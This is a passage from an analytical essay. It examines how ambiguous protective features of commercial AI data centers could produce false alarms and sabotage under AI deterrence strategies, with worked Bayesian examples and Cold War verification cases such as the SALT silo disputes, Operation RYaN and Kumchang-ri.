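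| New underground halls for a very large AI site | Prestige, or an unusually cautious owner | Protection from heavy attack | High during digging, low afterward | Strong |
| Interceptors or jamming equipment | Almost none, unless they protect a neighbor | Defense against drones and missiles | Medium | Strong |

How informative a feature is depends on which data centers are used for comparison. Very strict protection of model weights would be unusual at a data center that processes hotel bookings, but leading AI developers all have reason to want it. Interceptors are strong evidence of strategic hardening only if they protect the data center, and any near Stargate UAE might belong to the neighboring air base.

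An analyst should also be careful when combining features, because they may not be independent. Three independent features with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of about 3.4. But a single contract with a bank might require generators, guards and a distant second site. Together, the three features would then provide little more evidence than any one of them.

### Signals and indices

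A company can announce that its data center is commercial, but a rival has little reason to believe it. The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence about what an actor will do, signals and indices. As Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis* (2000), signals are statements of intention that are easy to make, while indices are too difficult to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Yarhi-Milo summarizes the usual argument for ignoring signals such as press releases: an action that requires no sacrifice is equally open to people with good and bad intentions, so it reveals nothing credible about their plans. By this argument, a press release has a likelihood ratio of one, so it should not change the rival's estimate of what the data center is for.

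A useful index is a feature that only one kind of owner would be willing to pay for or go without. High cost alone does not make a feature informative. A fleet of generators can cost tens of millions of dollars and still have a ratio close to one, because both kinds of owner want it. The missing backup power for Microsoft's AI chips in Atlanta is a good example of a useful index, because the chips would shut down in a grid outage even if Microsoft had left out the backup just to look harmless.

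Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. A government that wanted to harden a site discreetly could choose only measures that have a good commercial explanation. An analyst is therefore most likely to miss real hardening when it consists of the weak features in the table. Treating all of those features as suspicious would not help much, since nearly every ordinary site has some of them.

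Most data-center owners are not trying to signal anything to a foreign government. Jervis warns in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence policies are likely to misfire unless statesmen understand how their opponents see the world. A data-center company has even less reason than a statesman to think about this. It chooses generators to suit its customers and budget, and may never consider how the Chinese government would interpret them.

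### Whether protection pays for itself

One way to look for a useful index is to ask whether a business would buy the protection with its own money. It pays commercially if

yearly cost of protection < yearly fall in the probability of a destructive attack × loss from such an attack

The yearly cost includes upkeep and a share of the construction cost. If the protection stops only half of the attacks that would otherwise destroy the site, the probability of destruction falls by only half.

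The loss in the table is Epoch AI's $24.1 billion estimate for Fairwater Atlanta. The calculations assume that the protection works perfectly and lasts 20 years, and they exclude interest and upkeep. The risks are illustrative.

| Yearly risk of total loss | Value of preventing it, per year | Most that could be worth spending up front |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2.4 million | $48 million |
| 0.1% | $24 million | $482 million |
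| 1% | $241 million | $4.8 billion |
| 2% | $482 million | $9.6 billion |

Suppose a bunker for the site would add $5 billion to the construction cost, or $250 million a year over 20 years. It would pay for itself if the risk were above about 1% a year. In Georgia, where even 0.01% might be generous, the bunker would cost about 100 times what it was worth, so building one would be an anomaly. In the Gulf, after the strikes on Amazon, an owner could reasonably fear a 2% risk, which would make the bunker worth nearly twice its cost and a sensible purchase.

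Buying the bunker in the Gulf would not suggest that anyone valued the project more than an ordinary investor would, but if the bunker were in Georgia, an analyst would have to ask who had paid for it and why.

The result for Georgia does not depend much on the exact loss. At the price Microsoft is paying Nebius, 636 megawatts of AI computing would earn about $7.4 billion a year. If rebuilding took two years, the lost income would raise the owner's total loss from $24.1 billion to about $39 billion, but preventing it at a risk of 0.01% would still be worth only $3.9 million a year. The $24.1 billion figure overstates the loss once the equipment has aged, because Epoch AI's cost model attributes about two-thirds of a data center's cost to computers and networking, which lose value quickly.

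Hendrycks and colleagues expect full burial of the largest sites to cost several hundred billion dollars. Even if only $100 billion of that were the added cost of burial, it would come to $5 billion a year over 20 years, and for a site worth $24.1 billion it would pay only if the risk were above about 21% a year. Hardly any business would build where the risk was that high. A very large, newly dug AI site would therefore be hard to explain commercially even in the Gulf, while a reinforced roof or a small vault for backups could easily make sense. Brookings adds that physical hardening and air defenses may not reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones, which lowers the commercial value of both.

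### Where the cost test can mislead

Insurance changes who bears the loss. An owner with full cover has less reason to build a bunker, but its insurer might require one or offer a large discount for it. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so a Gulf owner may have to buy separate cover or bear the risk itself. An analyst who knew the policy terms could account for them, but the terms are usually private.

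Subsidies have a similar effect. If a government paid 80% of the cost of the $5 billion bunker, the owner would pay $50 million a year, and the bunker would be worth its cost to the owner at a risk of about 0.2% instead of 1%. The analyst would then have to explain the government's decision instead of the company's. The government might want to protect an important AI project, but it might equally want to protect tax records or attract foreign investors. A subsidy is some evidence of a strategic purpose, because an official thought the protection was worth public money, but officials also subsidize projects with no strategic purpose, such as sports stadiums.

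Prestige, like that of Bahnhof's bunker in Stockholm, can make expensive construction worthwhile even if it adds no protection. An impressive vault that brought in an extra $10 million a year from nervous customers could pay for itself even if nobody ever attacked it. Prestige is a more plausible explanation for a company that sells storage to the public than for one that trains its own models on a closed campus.

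Owners can also be wrong about the risk. A company in Georgia that believed it faced a 2% risk would overspend for entirely commercial reasons, perhaps because its directors had just read about the strikes on Yandex. The analyst needs to know what the owner believed when it approved the budget, and a rival government's own estimate of the risk is a poor substitute. A rival that does not intend to attack may find the owner's precautions especially hard to understand.

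The test is least useful for cheap measures. A distant copy of a checkpoint costs very little compared with the training run it preserves, so it passes the test almost anywhere, and satellite imagery cannot show it.

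## How ambiguous evidence turns into a false alarm

To judge how likely a data center is to be strategically hardened, an analyst has to combine the likelihood ratio of the evidence with the base rate. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how. In words, the odds that a site is hardened given the evidence are the odds before seeing the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In symbols, if H means that the site is hardened and E is the evidence,

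P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the base rate. P(E | H) is the share of hardened sites that show the evidence, and P(E | not H) is the share of all other sites that show it. The result, P(H | E), is the probability that a site showing the evidence is hardened.

### Four hardened sites among 400

Suppose a country has 400 large data centers and 4 of them are strategically hardened, a base rate of 1%. A foreign intelligence service looks for sites with a private power plant, heavy security and a distant second campus. This pattern appears at 90% of the hardened sites and 10% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 9.

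On average, the service will flag 3.6 of the 4 hardened sites and 39.6 of the 396 ordinary ones. That makes about 43 flagged sites, of which about 8% are hardened. Calculating with odds leads to the same result, since multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 9 makes them 9 to 99, or 1 to 11.

The pattern is useful evidence, since seeing it makes it about eight times as likely that a site is hardened. But eleven of every twelve flagged sites are ordinary, so a service that concludes a flagged site is hardened will usually raise a false alarm. It could easily make this mistake by reasoning that, because 90% of hardened sites show the pattern, a site with the pattern is 90% likely to be hardened.

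Now suppose the wait for a grid connection gets longer, so more developers build their own power plants, and the share of ordinary sites with the pattern rises to 30%.

| | Pattern at 10% of ordinary sites | Pattern at 30% of ordinary sites |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened sites flagged | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Ordinary sites flagged | 39.6 | 118.8 |
| All sites flagged | 43.2 | 122.4 |
| Chance that a flagged site is hardened | 8.3% | 2.9% |

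Nobody has hardened any sites in the meantime. An observer who still uses the old 10% figure will keep giving each flagged site an 8% chance of being hardened, but there are now 122 flagged sites instead of 43.

The jump in flagged sites should make the observer doubt the old figure. If ordinary practice had not changed, it would take about 103 hardened sites to produce 122 flags. A secret building program on that scale would be astonishing, but a frightened government might still believe in it.

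The real base rates for the United States and China are not public, but the rate for the biggest AI sites is probably low because large data centers are so difficult to bury. If one site in 400 were hardened instead of four, and 10% of ordinary sites showed the pattern, a flagged site would have only about a 2% chance of being hardened. If none were hardened, every alarm would be false, however good the evidence looked.

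### How sure a government needs to be

A government doesn't have to think a site is probably hardened before acting against it. Let p be the probability that the site is hardened, C the cost of acting if it turns out to be ordinary, and M the cost of doing nothing if it turns out to be hardened. A government that acts can expect to lose (1 − p)C, and one that does nothing can expect to lose pM. Acting is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

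p > C/(C + M)

If a miss seems 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/21, or about 5%. In the first version of the example, a flagged site's 8% chance is above that threshold. A careful government could therefore act against all 43 flagged sites while knowing that about 40 were ordinary. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings for much the same reason, even though they don't expect a fire.

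In the second version the correct probability is 3%, so a government with current figures would leave every site alone, while one with the old figures would act against 122.

Acting can mean anything from ordering photographs to launching missiles, and the threshold for each response depends on how much harm it would do if the site were ordinary. The ratios in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold |
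|---|---|---|
| More satellite images | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| Covert sabotage | 20 times | 4.8% |
| Overt cyberattack | 5 times | 17% |
| Missile strike | Equal | 50% |

On these figures, an 8% belief would justify photographing the site and secretly tampering with it, but not either kind of open attack. A false alarm is therefore much more likely to lead to a secret intrusion than to an open attack.

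The formula leaves out some reasons for caution. Sabotage may fail, and if it stopped the project only half the time, it would prevent only half of M. The threshold would then rise to about 9%, so an 8% belief would no longer be enough. The victim might also retaliate for a justified attack as well as a mistaken one. If it retaliated in both cases and the retaliation was as bad as a miss, a government would never gain by attacking, even if it were certain the site was hardened.

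The government may also be able to wait for a second test. If that test were as good as the first and independent of it, the result would make the decision easier by either raising the probability from 8% to 45% or lowering it to about 1%. But Jason Ross Arnold argues, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that a government might not dare to wait if AI progress came in sudden bursts, because its rival could reach superintelligence while the government was still checking. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side feels pressure to attack first because it expects the other to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough.

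### Errors that raise the estimate

Even a government that did these calculations correctly would suspect many ordinary sites. Several common errors would lead it to suspect more sites or to hold its suspicions more strongly.

One error is to count linked reports, like linked features, as independent. Suppose satellite images show the pattern at a site, and then a permit and a newspaper article describe the same power plant, guards and second campus. An analyst who counts the documents as a second test with a ratio of 9 will get a probability of 45%. But the documents only confirm that the analyst read the images correctly, so the correct probability is still about 8%. The error is easy to make when several agencies report on a site without mentioning that they all started from the same photograph.

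Worst-case analysis can do as much damage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks deep uncertainty about AI might make governments cautious. It might also, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), lead them to assume hostile intent and take risks to avoid a doom that seems inevitable. Suppose an analyst thinks the base rate of hardening is probably 1% but sees a one-in-ten chance that it is 10%. The weighted average is 1.9%, which gives a flagged site about a 15% chance of being hardened. If the analyst uses 10% to be safe, that chance rises to 50%.

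The threshold is only 5% because it already allows for the fear of a miss, so a government that also exaggerates the probability counts that fear twice. If an analyst, an agency director and a minister's adviser each double the odds as a precaution, odds of 1 to 11 (8%) become 8 to 11 (42%). The minister would have no way of knowing that most of the figure was precaution.

Outdated ideas of normal practice are especially dangerous in this industry because it changes so fast. On-site gas plants are now common in developers' plans, and the attacks of 2026 gave banks and cloud companies in some countries an ordinary reason to buy nets and concrete. An analyst whose idea of a data center dates from 2022 would find many of today's commercial sites strange.

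Analysts can also mistake secrecy for guilt. Suppose the owners of 95% of hardened sites and 60% of ordinary ones refuse to name the tenant. At a flagged site, a refusal should raise the probability that the site is hardened from 8% to about 13%, and a straight answer should lower it to about 1%. An analyst who treats a refusal as a confession and a straight answer as a cover story will grow more suspicious whatever the owner does.

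Arnold expects a race toward superintelligence to push both sides into extreme secrecy and intensive counterespionage, perhaps with disinformation to make their projects look less advanced. If so, nearly every leading AI site would be secretive, so at about the time secrecy began to look most sinister, it would be nearly worthless as evidence for telling the sites apart.

A foreign observer may also take a company for an arm of its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, quotes research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed humans at the board game Go. These writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An analyst with that habit would see a company's generators as the government's. The assumption has some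 basis, since the Pentagon buys AI from Google and several of its competitors. But a software contract is very little evidence about who chose the generators or why.

### From suspicion to attack

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a government mistaking a commercial AI data center for a strategically hardened one. MAIM's critics warn about false alarms without citing a real one. Arnold gives a hypothetical example in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence. In the closest real event in the same article, senior American policymakers were unprepared rather than falsely alarmed when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable and inexpensive model, in January 2025.

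The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because governments keep such judgments secret and MAIM was proposed only in 2025. Without a known case, any account of what happens after a false alarm involves a good deal of guesswork.

First, an analyst flags a site as suspicious. A false alarm is easiest to stop at this stage. A colleague could ask how many ordinary sites look the same, or find the permit that explains the power plant, and the suspicion would never leave the office.

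If the report reaches senior officials without being checked, the government may put its agencies on alert. The agencies may then order closer surveillance, and their hackers may look for a way into the site in case their leaders want one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that military hackers need little reason to do this, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already their job.

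The alert can then produce what seems like new evidence for the mistake. If the data center's owner discovers the hackers, it will tighten security and publish less about the site. The observer may see this as more hardening. But almost any company that had just found foreign hackers in its network would do the same, so the change has a likelihood ratio close to one. The observer could break this loop by asking the other government about the site, perhaps through the planned American-Chinese channel for talks on AI. The observer would need more than a denial in reply, but asking has little downside.

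A government that remains convinced may start counter-hardening, protecting its own data centers because it thinks its rival has done so. Suppose the alarmed country also has 400 large sites and raises its number of hardened ones from 4 to 20. The chance that a site flagged by the rival's analysts is hardened then rises from 8% to 32%. The first government's mistake alone has made its rival's suspicion about four times as likely to be correct.

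An agreement might prevent this step. Barnett and Scher raise the idea of an international ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines, along with early tracking of AI chips to make secret sites less likely. A ban on bunkers would be fairly easy to check because digging is visible, but it would not cover the spare generators and distant checkpoints that are most likely to cause the confusion.

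Covert sabotage could happen without a false alarm. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, played only once, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but the model predicts that they sabotage each other. Adding repeated play, powerful new weapons or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the outcome worse. If real governments behaved like the players in this model, they would already be looking for targets, and a false alarm would only help them choose one.

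Sabotage might also do less harm than either side expects. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached, and an AI developer could restore a version of its model from before the tampering. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has watched, players representing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. This slowed both sides down, but even missile strikes did not halt AI development. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they suggest that secret sabotage after a false alarm could cost the victim a lot of money without starting a war.

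The greater danger is that the victim overreacts. Barnett and Scher want governments to avoid large jumps in the severity of their responses, and to set up emergency channels and clear ways to back down. These measures would help only if the crisis moved slowly enough for officials to use them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that using AI for hostile acts short of open conflict could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual stages in between. It adds that nobody is sure where states would draw their red lines for AI, or how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be. In such a crisis, officials could mistake a cooling failure with an ordinary cause for the first attack.

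### The dispute over what rivals can see

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of this. Besides worrying about rumors of hardening, they want governments to learn to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody disables a data center that merely serves consumers. Arnold is not optimistic that the United States or China would make this distinction accurately and in time, for four reasons:

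- Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware.
- Progress may come too fast for spies to follow.
- The work is spread over many companies and sites.
- The spying needed to keep watch is hard to tell from stealing technology, so it may provoke the other side.

These objections are mainly about judging how advanced a rival's AI is. Judging whether a building is hardened is easier in one way, because a tunnel takes years to dig and cannot be moved. But spreading the work over more sites gives analysts more buildings to misread, and a rival that catches a spy may not care whether the spy was studying its AI or its buildings.

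In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM is weaker than nuclear deterrence because AI development has no single event that everyone would recognize as the moment to respond. A missile launch, by contrast, is unmistakable. They add that a developer could hide some of its work underground or spread it over many computers. Even a rival that could see all of it might misjudge how dangerous the AI was.

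Hendrycks has proposed a more specific red line: AI research carried out entirely by a large fleet of AI systems, with each generation designing the next. MIRI objects that this red line sits at the last point when anyone could respond, and that progress toward it will be gradual. It also finds a circular argument in the original paper. The threat of sabotage is supposed to give states leverage to demand inspections, but a credible threat needs a red line that states can monitor, and they can't monitor this one without inspections.

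Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be a problem in a race to superintelligence even without MAIM. They agree that it could lead states to escalate early or by mistake, and present MAIM's proposals for talks, inspections and graduated responses as a way to reduce that risk. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

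This answer is reasonable for AI progress, because the great powers would spy on each other's AI whatever strategists wrote, but it is less convincing for protection. A backup generator looks like a countermeasure only to a government that is thinking of cutting the power. The more a government relies on sabotage, the more closely it will study its rival's generators, guards and spare campuses, and the more ordinary sites it will find to worry about. MAIM therefore gives these features a significance they would not otherwise have.

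A government might respond to a data center's physical protection as well as to fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that hardens its project, while refusing demands for transparency and ignoring earlier escalations, would provide "ample confirmation of the rival’s belligerent intentions." A commercial owner could come close to this description by accident. It might keep buying generators for its customers, turn away foreign inspectors to protect trade secrets, and not realize that a diplomatic protest was about its building. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a state that defies repeated and explicit demands, which would be much stronger evidence than anything in a satellite image. The owner's government could also answer the demands itself. The risk is that an observer treats hardening alone as confirmation of hostile intent.

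They also defend vagueness, which restrains a government that knows it is approaching a line. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. But a developer ordering gas engines because the grid connection is late doesn't know there is a line, so the vagueness cannot influence its choice and only gives the observer more freedom to decide that the developer has crossed it.

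### Whether protection alone could provoke a strike

Many analysts doubt that a nuclear-armed state would attack another over something as ambiguous as a well-protected data center. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop the other's "ostensibly harmless activity." They make an exception for a rival that seems about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if its AI systems are visibly and rapidly improving themselves, but a data center's roof or generator is not evidence of such an advantage.

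Wildeford and Delaney point out that the attacker would also have to fear the response, and that most people regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data center as outrageous. The attacks of 2026 weaken the second point somewhat, especially Ukraine's, since Russia is a nuclear power. But Iran and Ukraine were already exchanging fire with their enemies, so the attacks are weak evidence of what a government would do in peacetime.

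*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper, concludes that leaders "might roll the iron dice" and start a preventive war only if they believed that artificial general intelligence was about to leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2025). They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without leading to a general war. Patell and Guest place this RAND work at the skeptical end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the other end.

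A mistaken belief that a site is hardened makes the rival's intentions look worse, but it also makes an attack look less likely to succeed. The belief may therefore discourage an attack if the protection appears complete, but protection that appears half built gives the attacker a reason to act before it is finished. An ordinary data center could be most at risk during construction, when satellites get their best view of the roof and the owner has published the least about what is underneath.

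Together, these arguments make a missile strike between nuclear powers over protection alone very unlikely. They are less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, such as the UAE, and they hardly apply to covert sabotage, which an attacker can hope to deny. Protection could also lead a government to attack if it already had other reasons to be afraid.

Uncertainty may hold that government back too. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. They think these doubts could keep the rival from starting a preventive war, and that modest reassurance might be enough to maintain them. Suppose the rival gives each of these three possibilities an even chance, and gives a flagged site an 8% chance of being hardened. The chance that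 the site is hardened and all three are true is then only about 1%.

A 1% probability is well under the 5% threshold, so a government that reasoned this way would not act. But if it thought a miss was 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%, and it would act at 1%. People who expect uncertainty to restrain an attacker and people who expect it to cause panic could agree on every probability and disagree only about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

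Analysts also disagree about whether hardening is bad news at all. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr argues that intelligence about a rival's AI will never be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and recalls an earlier warning from RAND researchers that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Mazarr would rather both countries promised not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its own. The model is the Cold War, when each side's nuclear forces could survive a first strike, so neither had much reason to launch one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

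If Mazarr is right, failing to notice a hardened data center would do little harm, and M would be small. If M equaled C, the threshold would be 50%, and almost none of the ambiguous features of commercial sites would bring an observer near it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a miss to be disastrous because they think sabotage may be the only way to stop a reckless project. Governments could tolerate ambiguous evidence more easily if they all shared Mazarr's view, but they may not. If the United States hardened its data centers on Mazarr's advice while China judged them by the standards of Hendrycks and Khoja, Chinese analysts would be right to call many of the sites hardened, and would have even more trouble recognizing the ordinary ones.

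## Past cases of misread construction and activity

Governments misread each other's construction and activity long before data centers became a concern. Some of the best-documented cases come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's missile bases from space and argued in private about what they saw.

### Two disputes over missile silos

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. Neither allowed inspectors. Each side checked on the other with satellites and radar, and promised not to obstruct this by deliberate concealment. Construction practices already in use were exempt from that promise.

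Starting in 1962, American crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos to keep the weather off while building and later modernizing the silos. The early shelters covered 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, while modernizing the silos and hardening them against attack, crews switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) reprints a State Department report that between four and twelve shelters were up at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

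Moscow objected that the shelters could be deliberate concealment. The American explanation was plausible, since the country had 1,000 Minuteman silos and covered about 1% of them at a time. But the Soviet complaint was also reasonable. The new shelters were almost four times as large as the biggest old ones, so they were hard to defend as an existing practice, and satellites could not see inside them, whatever their purpose. Sidney Graybeal, who had handled such complaints for the United States until 1976, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this was the only real and legitimate complaint the Soviets had made.

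In early 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half, but they were still about twice as large as the biggest old ones. The Soviets said the shelters still obstructed their view, and the Americans replied that they had done enough. In late 1978, during the SALT II talks, the Soviets added that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for single-warhead Minuteman missiles from those for the multiple-warhead version. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides banned such coverings in the SALT II treaty.

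The United States never proved that it had put up the shelters only because of the weather. After the two sides had argued for several years, it ended the dispute by taking the shelters down, at some inconvenience to itself.

The American and Soviet governments were each suspicious of the other's coverings but thought their own were harmless. In early 1977, the Americans saw a large net over a silo at a Soviet test range and objected that it could hide changes to the silo's dimensions. The Soviets answered that the 1972 rules did not apply to the work, but later removed the net.

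A dispute over silos began in 1973, when American intelligence found new silos of an unfamiliar design at several Soviet missile bases. The Interim Agreement banned construction of additional launchers after July 1, 1972, so new missile silos would have violated it. The Soviets said the silos were hardened launch-control posts.

The National Security Council discussed the silos in March 1975, along with three other complaints about Soviet behavior, according to minutes at the Ford Presidential Library. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, said at the meeting that Senator Henry Jackson was collecting ambiguities in the 1972 agreement to build a case against the next one. Officials therefore had both political and military reasons to want the question settled.

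American and Soviet representatives discussed the silos through 1975 and 1976 while the United States gathered more intelligence. In early 1977 the United States accepted that the silos were for launch control and closed the matter, though it kept watching them. The State Department does not say whether the talks or the intelligence did more to settle the question. The intelligence was probably essential, because the Soviet government would have given the same explanation even if it were false.

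The United States suspected a violation over these silos but never formally accused the Soviets of one, and the suspicion proved unfounded. American analysts correctly judged that the silos were built to survive a nuclear attack and were unsure only about what went inside. An analyst who correctly identifies a bunker under a data center would face the same uncertainty about its contents.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

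Both disputes went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had set up in December 1972, before either dispute arose. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who met in Geneva at least twice a year with their advisers. Either commissioner could call an extra session or write to the other between sessions. The United States had proposed such a forum in the second week of the original negotiations, according to a Ford administration paper at the Ford Presidential Library.

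The commission could consider possible violations and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". That wording let a government ask about a puzzling building without accusing anyone. The commission spent most of its time on routine work, such as agreeing how to dismantle a launcher so that rebuilding it would take longer than building a new one.

The Standing Consultative Commission met in private. Graybeal thought this let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders decided that somebody had cheated. Robert Buchheim, his successor, said Soviet officials tolerated the word "cheating" inside the room but took it badly in public. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that, because the meetings were private, the public heard specific charges but only general assurances in reply.

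The commission also dealt with one genuine failure. The Soviets were supposed to have dismantled 51 old launchers by early 1976 to make room for new ones on submarines, but they had not finished 41 of them on time. They admitted this before the Americans could raise it, and agreed not to send more replacement submarines on sea trials until the work was done. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the agreed procedures, and the only one he knew of. The admission probably made later Soviet explanations easier to believe.

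Some complaints were insincere. Buchheim said the Soviets insisted on discussing roughly as many American problems as Soviet ones. In early 1975 they asked about 177 obsolete Atlas and Titan I launchers, which the United States had deactivated by the end of 1966. It had sold some of them, and Senator Frank Church said one in Idaho now held pesticides and other poisons. The Americans described the launchers' condition, and the discussion stopped within months.

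Graybeal thought the Soviets already knew all this, since they could read the county sale records or drive to a silo and look. Buchheim agreed, but said the Soviets would never admit that a treaty provided for verification by reading *Time* magazine, and would insist on evidence from their own satellites. Public records can settle a sincere doubt, but a government that wants to keep a complaint alive can refuse to accept them.

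Critics thought the process too trusting. A critic in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued in 1978 that the ambiguities in SALT I were deliberate because they served Soviet weapons programs. The Senate Intelligence Committee found the commission valuable for resolving ambiguities, but expected the Soviets to exploit the wording of SALT II as far as they could and to continue nearly all their concealment.

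The channel also depended on leaders wanting to use it. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The commission still had the same powers that had helped settle the silo disputes.

### A fire mistaken for a laser

In 1975 American officials examined signs that the Soviets might be blinding US satellites with something like a laser, a possible breach of the Soviet promise not to interfere with them. Analysts concluded that the satellites had detected several large fires caused by breaks in Soviet natural gas pipelines, and that the fires had not impaired American monitoring. The United States therefore did not need to raise the matter with the Soviets in Geneva.

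Knowing more about what ordinarily happens in the gas industry was enough to settle the question inside the government. The mistake lasted longer outside the government, where newspapers reported the blinding as a Soviet violation and officials had to explain the fires to them.

### Operation RYaN

In 1981 the Soviet KGB began looking for signs that the West was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. It called the program RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Its officers mostly watched everyday life in and around government offices. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a list of 292 indicators, some concerning the White House parking lot, and says hundreds of officers worked on the program.

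The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which survived in the files of the East German secret police, lists signs such as officials working late and full parking lots. Preparations for a nuclear war might well produce these signs, but so might routine work such as preparing a budget.

A long list makes this problem worse. If each of the 292 indicators had a 1% chance of appearing in any month for an innocent reason, independently of the others, the KGB would see about three in an average month and at least one in 95% of months. Real indicators also tend to appear together, because one political crisis can keep several ministries working late. The months with the most indicators would therefore look especially frightening even if nobody was planning an attack.

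Much of what outsiders know about the program comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. In 1991 he published the instructions Moscow had sent to the London office in February 1983, which Unredacted (2014) calls the most comprehensive account of the operation. Among other things, Moscow told officers to watch the price paid to blood donors, since a government expecting heavy casualties might need more blood, but British donors were not paid.

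A KGB officer living in London could have corrected that mistake in an afternoon. But Gordievsky said that because Moscow had asked for alarming information, he and his colleagues reported it even though they did not believe it, and that their reports then increased the alarm in Moscow.

Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Fischer (1997), in a study published by the CIA, judged that the Soviet fears were closer to genuine than to propaganda. Another CIA article, quoted by the National Security Archive, called them exaggerated but "scarcely insane". The United States was deploying new missiles in Europe at the time, and in November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer. The National Security Archive (2018) acknowledges that little Soviet evidence exists apart from Gordievsky's, but has published documents showing that worry about war reached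 the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn.

Nothing in particular settled the question. Soviet officials could not ask about the parking lot without revealing that they were watching it, and the monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, when relations were much better. The program certainly took years of work by hundreds of officers. It may also have made war more likely in 1983, but nobody can say by how much.

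### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 American newspapers reported that intelligence agencies had found a huge excavation in the mountains at Kumchang-ri, North Korea. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. Some American officials suspected that the excavation was for a secret reactor or a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel.

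North Korea denied this but did not convincingly explain what the site was for. Its armed forces had been putting artillery, aircraft and factories underground for decades, so a large excavation in a North Korean mountain was much weaker evidence of a nuclear program than it would have been in most countries.

The two governments settled the matter by negotiating a visit. North Korea demanded $300 million for access but agreed in March 1999 without that payment. The United States promised more food aid and denied that the aid was connected to the access. An American team visited in May and found unfinished, mostly empty tunnels. The State Department reported that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout was unsuitable for a reactor. It added that North Korea could adapt the space with substantial changes. A return visit in May 2000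 found nothing to change this judgment.

Nine months passed between the newspaper reports and the first visit, which was enough time to remove equipment but not to disguise a chamber dug for a reactor. The inspectors could therefore judge fairly confidently whether the tunnels had been built to house a reactor, but they did not establish what the tunnels were for.

Suspicion about Kumchang-ri seriously strained the 1994 agreement, and Congress made funding for the agreement conditional on progress at the site. The United States learned little about the rest of North Korea from clearing Kumchang-ri. In 2002 American officials accused the country of running a secret uranium program elsewhere, and the agreement collapsed.

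### The al-Shifa factory

On August 20, 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in East Africa 13 days earlier. The CIA said a soil sample taken near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. American officials also believed that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, had financial ties to the factory.

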